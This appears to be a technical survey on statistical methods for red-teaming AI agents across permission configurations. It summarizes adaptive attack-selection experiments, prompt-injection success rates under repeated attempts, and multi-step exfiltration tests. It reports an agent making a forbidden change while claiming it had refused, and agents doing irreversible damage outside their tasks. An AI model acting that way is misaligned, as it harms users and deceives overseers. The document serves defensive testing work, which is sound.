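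The adaptive planners also made too little use of strategies that worked. Against Llama, Thompson sampling gave 121 of its 200 conversations to one strategy and none to two others. One of those two had succeeded in 25 of 28 conversations under equal allocation. Horal and colleagues chose UCB for a red-teaming competition because it spread its attempts more evenly. In the scored round against five competitors' models, UCB still made no attempts on 13 of the 35 pairings of strategy and model.

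UCB had the opposite problem when choosing among ten categories of harmful request. It had too few conversations for that many categories, so it divided the conversations almost equally and reached 85%, compared with 84% for equal allocation and 87.5% for epsilon-greedy.

#### Millions of combinations

The largest experiment chose from far more options than anyone could test. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, combined about 50,500 harmful requests with 13,311 attack tactics, which gives some 670 million pairs. In each of 10,000 trials, a small neural network scored 500 random pairs, and a form of Thompson sampling chose one. The network learned from the meaning of the text, so a result for one pair also changed its predictions for similar pairs. The researchers blocked successful pairs from being used again, and compared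 two versions of the method with random choice. The results against Llama-3-70B were:

| | Random pairs | Version that explores more | Version that exploits more |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Successful attacks | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different harmful requests among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Different tactics among them | 876 | 1,414 | 2,933 |

The version that exploits more had five times as many successes as random choice but covered only 1.2 times as many different requests. The version that explores more had far fewer successes but covered 1.5 times as many different requests. Blocking exact repeats therefore did not stop the method from returning to similar requests. Which version is better depends on whether the tester counts successes or different requests.

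The network's training also helped against another model. After training against Mistral-7B, the version that exploits more succeeded in 25.4% of trials against Llama-3-70B without further training. Random pairs succeeded in 8.8%, and the same method trained on Llama-3-70B itself succeeded in 45.0%. This is encouraging for testers who have to start again with each new release, but Zymet and colleagues used 10,000 trials to train the network, over 12 times the office tester's whole budget.

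### No direct test on permission settings

No published experiment appears to have compared ways of dividing a security testing budget among permission configurations. Several are similar, but each differs in what it allocates or in the target of its search.

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) varies permission settings but does not compare ways of allocating trials among them, so it does not measure the gain from adaptive methods. It tests nine security mechanisms in six coding-agent harnesses. Turning on automatic approval raised the success rate of attacks in all six. Read-only mode and network isolation lowered it but also made the agents much less useful.

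*HARBOR* (2026) searches combinations of a harness's on-off features, as a permission tester would, but it looks for the combination that performs tasks best within a cost limit. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) does test security. It tries each new harness design on a small mix of harmless and hostile tasks, then runs the full test only on designs that pass. This saves money for a developer who wants a safe design, but a tester looking for dangerous configurations would want to keep testing the ones that fail.

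*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* is the closest study that allocates a budget across whole agent configurations, each a combination of model, harness and settings. Its target for selection quality only required an affordable agent whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the best one. On the main programming benchmark, testing every candidate on the same random tasks cost $756 to reach this target, while successive halving cost less than half as much. On another benchmark, both methods cost about $73. Even with a budget of a quarter of the cost of full testing, successive halving chose the single best affordable agent only 60.5% of the time on the main benchmark. A security tester trying to find the single most dangerous configuration would probably have similar difficulty.

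### What would carry over to permissions?

An adaptive method's gain over equal allocation can't exceed the highest failure rate divided by the average, with both weighted by severity if severity counts. This limit would also apply to permission settings because it follows from arithmetic. In the airline experiment, equal allocation scored about 1.24 per trial and the maximum was 5, so no method could have scored more than about four times as much. The limit for permission settings can be much lower, as it was in the tests by Puppala and colleagues and in the router attacks.

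A tester with many scenarios has more to gain from adaptive methods, which did best when the budget was small compared with the number of options and failure rates varied widely among them. If the office tester uses 50 scenarios, 810 trials can cover at most a fifth of the 4,050 pairs of configuration and scenario. Some pairs will probably fail far more often than others, as the airline scenarios did.

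Adaptive methods may learn more slowly on the office agent than they did in these experiments. In the airline tests, a tester using equal allocation saw a failure about every two trials. If the office agent fails in 5% of trials, testing each of the 81 configurations once would reveal only about four failures, and most of the configurations that can fail would show no failure, just like those that cannot. An adaptive method would then use much of its budget finding the configurations that fail, so it could easily gain less than these experiments suggest.

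Shared information, however, could help more with permissions than it did with airline tasks, because four settings describe an office configuration completely, while the airline features described each scenario only roughly. The benefit would be smaller if failures depend on particular combinations of permissions.

Results from an earlier release of the agent are probably the easiest information to get. In the attack-scheduling experiment, choosing attacks by their past success rates worked nearly as well as online learning until the defence changed. A tester could therefore start from the previous release's failure rates but give them little weight, especially if the update changed how the harness enforces permissions.

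A direct test would be affordable. Researchers could run each of the 81 office configurations 100 times in one scenario and replay the results for each allocation method, as Maji and Ghose Chowdhury did. The 8,100 trials would cost about $3,900 at 48 cents each, and Wiedmann and colleagues have already run slightly more in their study of agent settings. Researchers could then count each method's total failures and the number of different configurations that failed, which would show whether its gain came from finding new failing configurations or from repeating failures in known ones.

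## Does the best allocation depend on what the tester wants to know?

Different testing goals call for different splits of the same budget. Most adaptive methods for security testing try to produce as many failures as possible. A tester may instead want to know how often the agent fails on average, which configurations fail more often than a set limit, or which configuration is safest.

Suppose three configurations have failure rates of 30%, 5% and 0.1%, and the tester has 300 trials. If the tester somehow knew these rates, the best splits would be roughly:

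| Goal | Trials at 30% | Trials at 5% | Trials at 0.1% |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Find as many failures as possible | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate the average failure rate | 194 | 92 | 14 |
| Decide which configurations exceed a 10% limit | 43 | 243 | 14 |
| Choose the safest configuration | 17 | 182 | 101 |

For the last two goals, the table gives the split that makes the chance of a wrong answer fall fastest as the budget grows. With the 10% limit, most trials go to the configuration at 5%, because the other two are so far from the limit that a few trials can show which side they are on. To choose the safest configuration, the tester mainly has to compare the two with the lowest rates. Even the split that gives the most trials to the configuration that fails once in a thousand trials has only about a 10% chance of revealing that failure.

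### Estimating the average failure rate

Let *w<sub>i</sub>* be the weight of configuration *i* in the average, such as its share of customers. The tester estimates the average failure rate by adding up *w<sub>i</sub>f<sub>i</sub>*/*n<sub>i</sub>*, and the variance of this estimate is

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{w_i^2\, p_i(1-p_i)}{n_i}.$$

One more trial of configuration *i* reduces the variance by

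$$\frac{w_i^2\, p_i(1-p_i)}{n_i(n_i+1)}.$$

If this reduction is larger for one configuration than for another, the tester should move a trial to the first. At the best split, the reductions are therefore about equal, which requires

$$n_i \propto w_i\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. For rates of 0.3, 0.05 and 0.001, the square roots are 0.458, 0.218 and 0.032, so with equal weights the configurations get about 65%, 31% and 4% of the trials. The standard error of the average is then 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for an equal split. An equal split would need about 464 trials to get the same standard error as Neyman allocation.

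The rare failure gets few trials because it hardly affects the average. This changes if the tester wants to estimate average harm, because the tester then multiplies each weight by a severity score. If the rare failure does a thousand times as much harm as the other two, its configuration gets 98% of the trials. However, a tester who has not thought of that failure cannot give it a severity score.

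Costs also change the split. If one trial of configuration *i* costs *c<sub>i</sub>*, the rule becomes

$$n_i \propto w_i\sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{c_i}},$$

so a configuration whose trials cost four times as much gets half as many of them.

#### When the tester doesn't know the rates

If the tester runs a few trials of each configuration and puts the observed rates into the formula, the formula assigns no further trials to any configuration that passed all its first ones, because its observed variance is zero.

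*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) avoids this with a form of Thompson sampling. The method starts with at least two results from each group. It then draws a plausible variance for each group and picks the group where another result would reduce the overall variance most. A group with few results can still produce a high draw, even if those results were all the same.

The researchers tested the method on groups of examples for a model to classify, not on permission configurations. In one simulation, five groups had error rates from 2% to 35%, and the benchmark was Neyman allocation using the true variances. TS-Neyman's mean squared error was at most 14% higher than the benchmark's, and equal allocation's was 36% to 49% higher. A rule that always relied on the observed variances had 5 to 79 times the benchmark's error.

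On real online comments, TS-Neyman's gain over equal allocation was smaller, with a 7% to 14% reduction in mean squared error. The classifier's error rate ranged from 2.1% on its most confident fifth of comments to 31.2% on its least confident fifth. With a budget of 2,000 labels, TS-Neyman assigned 695 to the least confident group, close to the ideal 703, while the rule that relied on observed variances assigned 1,506.

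For the office agent, two initial trials of each configuration would use 162 of the 810 trials. Morikawa and colleagues warn that a method aimed at a single average can neglect groups that matter for safety. They recommend setting a minimum number of observations for every group, publishing the number each received, and choosing measures for individual groups in advance.

### Deciding which configurations exceed a limit

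A company might allow a configuration only if its failure rate is below 10%. *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (2016) compares this kind of decision to an exam, in which every candidate above the mark passes, and compares the search for the best options to a contest. To decide which configurations to allow, the tester needs the most trials for those with failure rates near 10%.

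A result from Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, shows how quickly the number grows. Suppose a configuration's true failure rate is *q*, and the limit is *L*. The tester wants to approve it with probability 1 − *β*, and to approve a configuration at the limit with probability at most *α*. The expected number of trials is then at least

$$\frac{\mathrm{kl}(1-\beta,\alpha)}{\mathrm{kl}(q,L)}, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

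The function kl measures how easily trials can distinguish two rates. With *α* at 5%, *β* at 10% and a limit of 10%, the minimum is about 33 trials for a true rate of 1%, 142 for 5% and 1,000 for 8%. The office tester could spend the whole budget on one configuration with a true rate of 8% and still not know whether it meets the limit, so it may be better to leave some configurations undecided.

A limit on failures alone would also favour configurations that can do very little. In their experiment, Zhao and colleagues approved a change to an agent only if one-sided 95% bounds put its harm rate at no more than 25% and its task success at no less than 37%.

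#### An adaptive method for limits

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, developed an adaptive method for counting how many prompts meet a threshold. Applied to configurations, it would work as follows. The tester keeps a Beta distribution for each failure rate and calculates *γ<sub>i</sub>*, the probability that configuration *i* is within the limit. The uncertainty in the number of configurations within the limit is

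$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\gamma_i(1-\gamma_i).$$

A configuration adds most to this sum when *γ<sub>i</sub>* is 0.5 and almost nothing when the verdict is nearly certain. The tester runs the next trial on the configuration where they expect it to reduce the sum most.

The experiments divided runs among prompts and tasks and kept permissions fixed. The table shows how much of the budget the adaptive method saved while matching the accuracy that equal allocation reached with the full budget.

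| Test | Required pass rate | Budget saved |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| GAIA (27 questions that need web research) | 50% to 95% | 40% to 67% |
| ALFWorld (15 simulated household tasks) | 50% to 95% | 20% to 53% |
| JailbreakBench (100 harmful requests) | 50% to 80% | 54% to 84% |
| JailbreakBench | 95% (the main setting) | None |

On JailbreakBench, a pass meant that the model refused a request, and it refused nearly every request in nearly every run. About ten refusals in a row are good evidence that the true refusal rate for a request is above 80%, so the adaptive method could soon move on to the few doubtful requests. Good evidence for a rate above 95% takes dozens of refusals per request, so almost every request needed more runs and the method had little reason to favor some over others.

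An office agent that rarely fails would pose the same problem. With a limit of 5%, most of the 81 configurations would still be undecided after ten trials without a failure, and adaptive allocation would probably save little. With a limit of 20%, adaptive allocation could quickly set aside the configurations that show no failures.

The savings on the agent tasks also depend on what the error is measured against. After an average of ten runs per GAIA question, equal allocation's error was 3.4 times that of the adaptive method when Kher and colleagues measured it against the estimate from all their data. It was only 1.11 times as large when measured against a simple count of questions whose observed pass rate met the threshold. They note that this count is unreliable because it rests on 20 runs per question. The savings therefore show how quickly the method approaches the answer from a larger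 test, which may differ from the truth.

The adaptive method was also slow to cover JailbreakBench at the 95% threshold. When equal allocation had run every request once, the adaptive method had run only 26% of them, and it needed four times that budget to run them all. A tester with 81 configurations and a tight budget could therefore leave some configurations untested.

### Choosing the safest configuration

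The configuration with every permission turned off will usually be the safest, so a more useful goal is to find the one that fails least among those that can do the job. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* considers a similar problem, with a cap on running costs instead of a requirement that the configuration can do the job. Successive halving suits this goal if the tester drops the half with the highest observed failure rates in each round, which reverses the rule for finding dangerous configurations.

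At a quarter of the cost of full testing, the method often missed the best affordable agent on that study's main programming benchmark, but the agents it chose were on average only 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the best. A company choosing a permission configuration may likewise accept one that is nearly the safest.

Rare failures make halving less reliable. Suppose one office configuration never fails and the other 80 fail 10% of the time. The first round has about 115 trials, so only about 11 configurations will fail. The tester has to drop 40, so about 29 must be chosen at random from the roughly 70 with clean results. The configuration that never fails therefore has only about a 59% chance of surviving this round.

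Even a full test may not separate two candidates. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* compares pairs of agents on the same *n* tasks, using only the tasks where one succeeds and the other fails. If all *m* of those tasks favour the same agent, the exact test gives a *p*-value of

$$2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m.$$

This p-value falls below 0.05 only when *m* is at least six, so the smallest difference in success rates that the test can detect is 6/*n*. With the study's 48 programming tasks, that is 12.5 percentage points. More realistically, each agent wins on some tasks, and the true difference then has to be about 20.7 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. If the office tester ran two configurations once each on the same ten scenarios, the smallest detectable difference would be 60 points.

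Stopping early saves money but makes the choice worse. One stopping rule cut spending by 16.1% of the available budget but also lowered the share of acceptable choices from 75.6% to 61.4%.

### Why adaptive results give misleading failure rates

A tester who has used an adaptive method to find failures may also want to report failure rates from the same results. The simplest mistake is to divide all failures by all trials. In Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's airline experiment, this calculation would make the same agent appear to fail about 88% of the time under the best adaptive method and about 43% under equal allocation.

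Calculating a separate rate for each configuration removes this error but leaves another. Nie, Tian and colleagues prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) that, for common adaptive methods, the observed rate of each option is too low on average. If a configuration fails unusually often at first, the method tests it more, and its observed rate falls back towards the true one. If it fails unusually rarely, the method tests other configurations instead, and the low rate goes uncorrected.

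Their smallest example has two options. The tester tries each once, then gives a third trial to the one with the higher observed rate, or to option 1 if they are tied. With true rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the average errors are

$$\text{bias}_1 = -\tfrac12\, p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2, \qquad \text{bias}_2 = -\tfrac12\, p_2(1-p_2)(1-p_1).$$

If the true rates are 20% and 60%, the observed rates average 15.2% and 50.4%. The error is largest when an early result strongly affects how many more trials an option gets. A method that always picks the option with the highest observed rate can underestimate the others indefinitely, because it never tries some of them again. Epsilon-greedy keeps returning to every option at random, so its errors shrink towards zero in a long test.

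#### When the observed rate is too high

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, show that the rule for stopping a test and the choice of which result to report can push the error the other way. For any one configuration, the average error is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p_i] - p_i = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat p_i, n_i)}{\mathbb{E}[n_i]},$$

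where $\hat p_i$ is the observed failure rate. When more failures lead to more trials, the covariance is positive and the observed rate is too low. When failures end the test, the covariance is negative and the rate is too high. For example, if the tester runs a configuration until its first failure, the observed rate averages

$$\frac{p\ln(1/p)}{1-p},$$

which is 15.8% for a configuration with a true rate of 5%.

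The highest observed failure rate also overstates the true rate on average, even when every configuration gets the same number of trials. If all 81 office configurations had a true failure rate of 10% and were tested ten times each, the highest observed rate would average about 38%. An adaptive search that reports the most dangerous configuration can therefore overstate that configuration's failure rate and understate the rates of those it stopped testing. Shin and colleagues prove that one widely used version of UCB always overstates the rate of the option it selects at the end.

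If a tester searches for failures for a fixed number of trials and then recommends the configuration with the lowest observed failure rate, that configuration will look safer than it is, because both the search and the selection bias its observed rate downward.

### Correcting the estimates

#### A separate random sample

The most dependable way to correct the bias is to estimate failure rates from trials that the adaptive method did not choose. Nie and colleagues tested a version that takes two results each time and uses one to guide the search and the other only for the estimate. This removed the bias but left half the data out of the estimate. In their short simulations, the mean squared error was between 1% and 35% higher than with the uncorrected estimates.

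A smaller sample is enough if the tester only needs the overall average failure rate. If that rate is 10%, the tester could estimate it with a standard error of at most 2.4 percentage points by running two trials of each office configuration, but would learn very little about any single configuration.

*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* found a similar benefit when estimating costs. Choosing tasks of medium difficulty helped distinguish agents, but it led to an estimate 20.4% below the cost of the whole programming benchmark, because the hardest tasks cost more. A separate random sample brought the estimate within 1% of the true cost. The random sample worked less well on a science benchmark, where the estimate remained about 15% too low.

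#### Reweighting by selection probability

If the tester records the probability *π<sub>t</sub>*(*i*) that the method would pick configuration *i* for trial *t*, an unbiased estimate of its failure rate is

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{t=1}^{B}\frac{\mathbf{1}[A_t=i]\,F_t}{\pi_t(i)}.$$

Results count for more when they come from configurations that the method rarely picks. This makes up for the missing trials, but it also lets a single result dominate the estimate. Under epsilon-greedy with *ε* = 0.1, a neglected office configuration has a probability of 0.1/81 of getting each trial, so one failure has a weight of 810. With 810 trials, that one failure produces an estimated failure rate of 100%.

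In the simulations by Nie and colleagues, reweighting raised the mean squared error to between 2.4 and 4 times that of the uncorrected estimates. Reweighting also requires every configuration to have some chance of selection in every trial, but basic UCB gives all but one of them no chance.

Nie and colleagues propose a statistical model of the selection process as an alternative. It removed at least 82% of the bias in their short simulations and reduced the mean squared error in every case. But the tester has to know the exact selection rule and add random noise to the selections during the test, so the method cannot correct results already collected.

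#### Intervals that allow early stopping

An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the tester fixed the number of trials in advance. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the 95% guarantee may fail if the tester checks the interval after every result and stops when it looks good. Each check adds another chance of a misleading result.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each trial, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. The tester can therefore stop at any time. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple version. After *n* trials of a configuration, the interval extends on either side of the observed rate by

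$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}.$$

For 95% confidence, *δ* is 0.05. The values *δ<sub>n</sub>* add up to *δ*, dividing this 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points. To apply a limit, the tester can use the stopping rule in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), which ends the test once the whole interval lies on one side of the limit.

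The flexibility makes the intervals wider. After 100 trials, this version extends 26 percentage points each way, compared with 14 for the matching interval with a fixed number of trials. After ten trials, it extends 66 points each way, which makes it almost useless. More elaborate sequences give narrower intervals, but none can make ten trials very informative.

Confidence sequences remain valid when an adaptive method chooses which configuration to test next, but the observed rate at the centre of each interval is still biased. Each sequence also covers only one configuration. With 81 sequences at 95% confidence, the tester could expect up to four to miss the true rate at some point. For 95% confidence in all of them together, the tester can divide *δ* by 81, which widens the interval after 100 trials to about 30 points each way.

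## What does it mean when a configuration shows no failures?

If the office agent fails in 1% of trials, a configuration has a 90% chance of showing no failures in ten trials, and most of the tester's results will be zeros. A fairly dangerous configuration can also show no failures by chance, so the tester needs to know how high the true failure rate could still be.

### The zero-failure bound

A configuration with failure rate *p* passes one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and passes *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean result becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

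$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, written mainly for surgeons, takes the rule from a 1983 paper by Hanley and warns against calling a technique safe just because no patient has yet had a complication.

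| Clean trials of one configuration | Exact bound | 3/*n* | Plan for the office agent |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | Equal allocation |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | Covering array for combinations of three |
| 90 | 3.3% | 3.3% | Covering array for pairs |
| 810 | 0.37% | 0.37% | Whole budget on one configuration |

The 95% is how often the method gives a correct bound. A configuration that fails 30% of the time still passes ten trials in a row about 3% of the time, and in those cases the 26% bound is wrong. Choosing what to test next based on earlier results biases observed failure rates, but this bound remains valid if the tester counts every trial of the configuration from the first.

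A bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that cautious bounds can backfire in later calculations. For example, a tester who multiplied each bound by a severity score would rank a configuration with no failures in ten trials (a bound of 26%) as riskier than an equally severe one with ten failures in 100 (a bound of about 16%).

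Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior that includes everything the tester already knows. They also point out that priors meant to be neutral can give different results. After ten trials with no failures, the Beta(1,1) prior gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 24%. With Beta(½,½), another common neutral prior, that upper bound is 17%. The tester who expected a rate of about 5% and started from Beta(1,19) gets an upper bound of 10%, but most of the evidence behind that figure comes from the prior.

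### How many trials does a rare failure need?

The same equation gives the number of trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

At 48 cents and 185 seconds per trial, the requirements for a single configuration are:

| True failure rate | Trials | Cost | Time, one after another |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $140 | 15 hours |
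| 1 in 500 | 1,497 | $720 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $1,440 | 6 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $14,400 | 64 days |

If the office tester ran all 810 trials in the budget on a single configuration that fails once in 500 trials, they would have an 80% chance of seeing a failure. Running 1,497 trials of each of the 81 configurations would cost about $58,000.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares these requirements with eight widely used test suites for AI models. Seven have enough prompts to test for a failure rate of one in 100. The largest has 2,100 prompts, which is too few to test for a rate of one in 1,000.

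### Groups too small for a verdict

Experiments on agents often have far fewer runs per group. Dhuri tested coding agents on repositories in three versions: with no rules file, with a file of security rules, and with a neutral file of the same length. Three agents together made 15 runs per version for each of four kinds of forbidden shortcut. No agent crossed a boundary in the version with no file or the version with security rules.

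Zero failures in 15 runs is consistent with a failure rate of up to 18%. Dhuri had decided beforehand not to give a verdict on fewer than 20 observations, so he gave none on any of the four boundaries. Both versions had zero failures, and his interval for the difference between their failure rates runs from 20 percentage points in favour of one version to 20 in favour of the other.

An error in the script that ran the experiment also makes the zeros at three of the four boundaries uninformative. It caused a filter to block forbidden requests in both versions, so no agent could have crossed those boundaries. The zeros reflect the agents' choices only at the fourth boundary, where a file urged the agent to add an invented software package.

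Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026), in *ANI-Gamut*, came closer to varying permissions. They had an agent manage a computer network through interfaces ranging from an unrestricted shell to a narrow set of service requests. The agent did not damage other customers' services through any interface, but they tested each interface only 20, six or four times, so the true damage rates could still be as high as 14%, 39% and 53%, respectively. They attribute the absence of damage to the network's isolation of its customers from one another, and use the rule of three to calculate how many runs a full test would need.

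Showing that one configuration is safer than another takes more trials than putting an upper bound on the failure rate of one. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,679 trials of each configuration to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

### Claims about all 81 configurations at once

If every office configuration fails 30% of the time, there is a 90% chance that at least one of the 81 passes all ten of its trials. The tester would then wrongly report that that configuration's failure rate is at most 26%.

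Dividing the 5% risk by 81, as with confidence sequences, gives a bound that covers all the configurations together:

$$1 - \left(\frac{0.05}{81}\right)^{1/10} \approx 52\%.$$

With ten trials each, the tester can therefore say only that every clean configuration fails at most about half the time. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives the matching version of the rule of three for *M* categories, ln(*M*/0.05)/*n*. This formula works well for large samples, but with ten trials it gives a looser bound of 74%.

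Colombi and colleagues warn that correcting only for the configurations that came out clean loses the guarantee. In the example with a 30% failure rate everywhere, exactly one configuration comes out clean in about 23% of tests. In each of those tests, the tester would make no correction and report a bound of 26%, which is below the true rate, so the risk of error would be at least 23%.

The tester can keep the 26% bound by deciding beforehand to make a claim only if all 810 trials are clean. If any configuration fails more than 26% of the time, the chance that all 810 are clean is less than 5%. The drawback is that a single failure in any trial leaves the tester with no claim.

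### How much does one clean run miss?

Audits commonly run each task only once. *No Task Fails Every Time* measured how often such audits miss damage. Agents handled customer-service and IT-support tasks in a simulated company. After each run, a program compared the whole database with its starting state to find irreversible changes outside the task. The study covered 2,128 runs of nine models.

In the development set, 13 model-task pairs caused damage at least once. On average, a single run of one of these pairs caused no damage 80% of the time. For models kept back to confirm the findings, the figure was 57.5%, but it is based on five pairs, and the study's plan required eight. The 80% figure is also less reliable because the study adjusted its tasks using the same models.

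Claude Opus 4.6 did damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run has an 84% chance of showing no damage, and an auditor needs 18 runs to bring the chance of seeing none below 5%. The tasks were chosen because damage might happen sometimes, so these figures show how easily an audit can miss intermittent damage but don't estimate how common it is in ordinary use.

The title's claim also rests on a count of zero, since none of the five damaging pairs in the confirmation set failed on every run. With only five pairs, the true share of damaging pairs that fail on every run could still be as high as 45%. If the share is taken over all pairs, using the 60 in the set, the upper bound is 4.9%.

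The study also found failures that a weaker check would have missed. Llama 3.3 70B made a forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs of one task while stating that it had refused, so a grader who read only its messages would have marked those runs safe. If a check catches a share *d* of failures, clean trials put a limit on *dp*, and the bound on the true rate becomes

$$p \le \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/n}}{d}.$$

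With a check that catches half of all failures, ten clean trials leave a rate of up to 52% for a single configuration.

### What can a clean red-team result establish?

Kaur measures a clean result by how far it should change a tester's mind. Suppose the agent has either an elevated failure rate *p* or an acceptable rate *rp*, where *r* is less than 1. After *n* clean trials, the tester should multiply the odds in favour of the elevated rate by

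$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n.$$

With 520 trials, an elevated rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%, the factor is 0.77. A tester who began with even odds would still put the chance of the elevated rate at about 43%.

Suppose the tester can afford at most *N* trials and wants a clean result to cut the odds to a fraction *τ* of what they were. Kaur proves that this is possible only if the elevated rate is above a boundary, which for rare failures is about

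$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N(1-r)}.$$

Suppose the acceptable failure rate is half the elevated one. If the office tester's 810 trials show no failures, the odds that the configuration has the elevated rate fall to a tenth of their earlier value or less, provided the elevated rate is above about 0.57%. With only ten trials, the exact formula puts that threshold at 34%. To reduce the odds as much for an elevated rate below the threshold, the tester needs a larger budget, a better-targeted attack or another kind of evidence.

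The right *τ* depends on how bad each kind of error is. If releasing an unsafe agent is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are even, *τ* is 1/100. If the elevated rate is again twice the other rate, the tester needs 915 clean trials when the elevated rate is 1%, and 9,204 when it is 0.1%.

Kaur also calculates that, for an elevated rate of 1%, 520 trials with no failures are 1.4 times as strong as evidence as 520 trials with one failure. Both results are evidence for the lower rate, because an agent with a 1% rate would fail about five times in 520 trials. For elevated rates below about 0.13%, the single failure is the stronger evidence, and it supports the elevated rate. A reproducible failure also proves that the agent can take the harmful action, which no number of clean trials can disprove.

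#### Assumptions behind the theorem

The theorem holds for one fixed definition of failure, since a stricter one raises the rate. It also needs trials that are nearly independent, and variations on the same attack usually are not. For groups of *m* trials with correlation *ρ*, a common correction divides the number of trials by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

If the office tester ran each of 81 attacks ten times, and results from the same attack had a correlation of 0.1, the 810 trials would give about as much information as 426 independent ones. An attacker who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial.

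A clean result applies only to the kinds of input tested. Kaur found that prompts in two popular attack benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user requests. Those requests came mostly from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks match real attacks. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that a clean test also cannot guarantee the safety of a system whose behaviour later changes.

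### Attackers can try again

A failure rate describes one attempt, but an attacker can often make many. After *n* clean trials, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds could be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{k/n}.$$

If an attacker makes 25 independent attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that at least one succeeds is 8.8% after 810 clean trials and over 99.9% after ten. To lower that bound to 5%, the tester would need about 1,460 clean trials.

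*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested the effect of repeating attacks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Hidden instructions told the agent to carry out five harmful tasks. The attacks' average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each task to 80% with 25.

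If each attempt had the same independent 57% chance of success on every task, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded. The lower figure suggests that the agent consistently resisted some tasks and that success rates across tasks varied widely around the average.

Newer models are much harder to attack, but repeated attempts still raise the chance of success. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes attack success rates against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The rate against GPT 5.6 Sol was 20.0% within 15 attempts.

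People who keep changing their attacks can find failures that a fixed test misses. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, an average of about 19,000 per model, and succeeded at least once against each model.

### Dangers that take several steps

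Some harmful acts require an agent to complete several steps in order, such as finding a file, obtaining a password, opening a connection and sending the data. Testers can check each step separately by starting the agent from a prepared state. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), what a clean result from these tests establishes depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails a step.

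The team reanalysed a 2024 test in which two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four steps. They calculated how many attempts at single steps an agent could make while its chance of completing all four stayed at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence:

| After a failed attempt | Attempts covered by the same 40 clean runs |
| :-- | :-- |
| The agent returns to the start | 169, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof |
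| The agent keeps its progress | 10 |

With 40 clean runs in all, the product of the four success rates is largest when each is 1 − 0.025<sup>1/40</sup>, or 8.8%. If failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. Such a streak can begin at *B* − 3 points in *B* attempts, so the chance of completion is at most

$$(B-3)\,p^4,$$

which stays below 1% up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, any four successes will do. The chance is then 0.8% with ten attempts and 1.2% with 11.

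An agent with permission to write files can save what it has learned and resume after a failed attempt, while one without that permission may have to start again. The same clean test results could therefore support a much weaker claim about the first agent than about the second.

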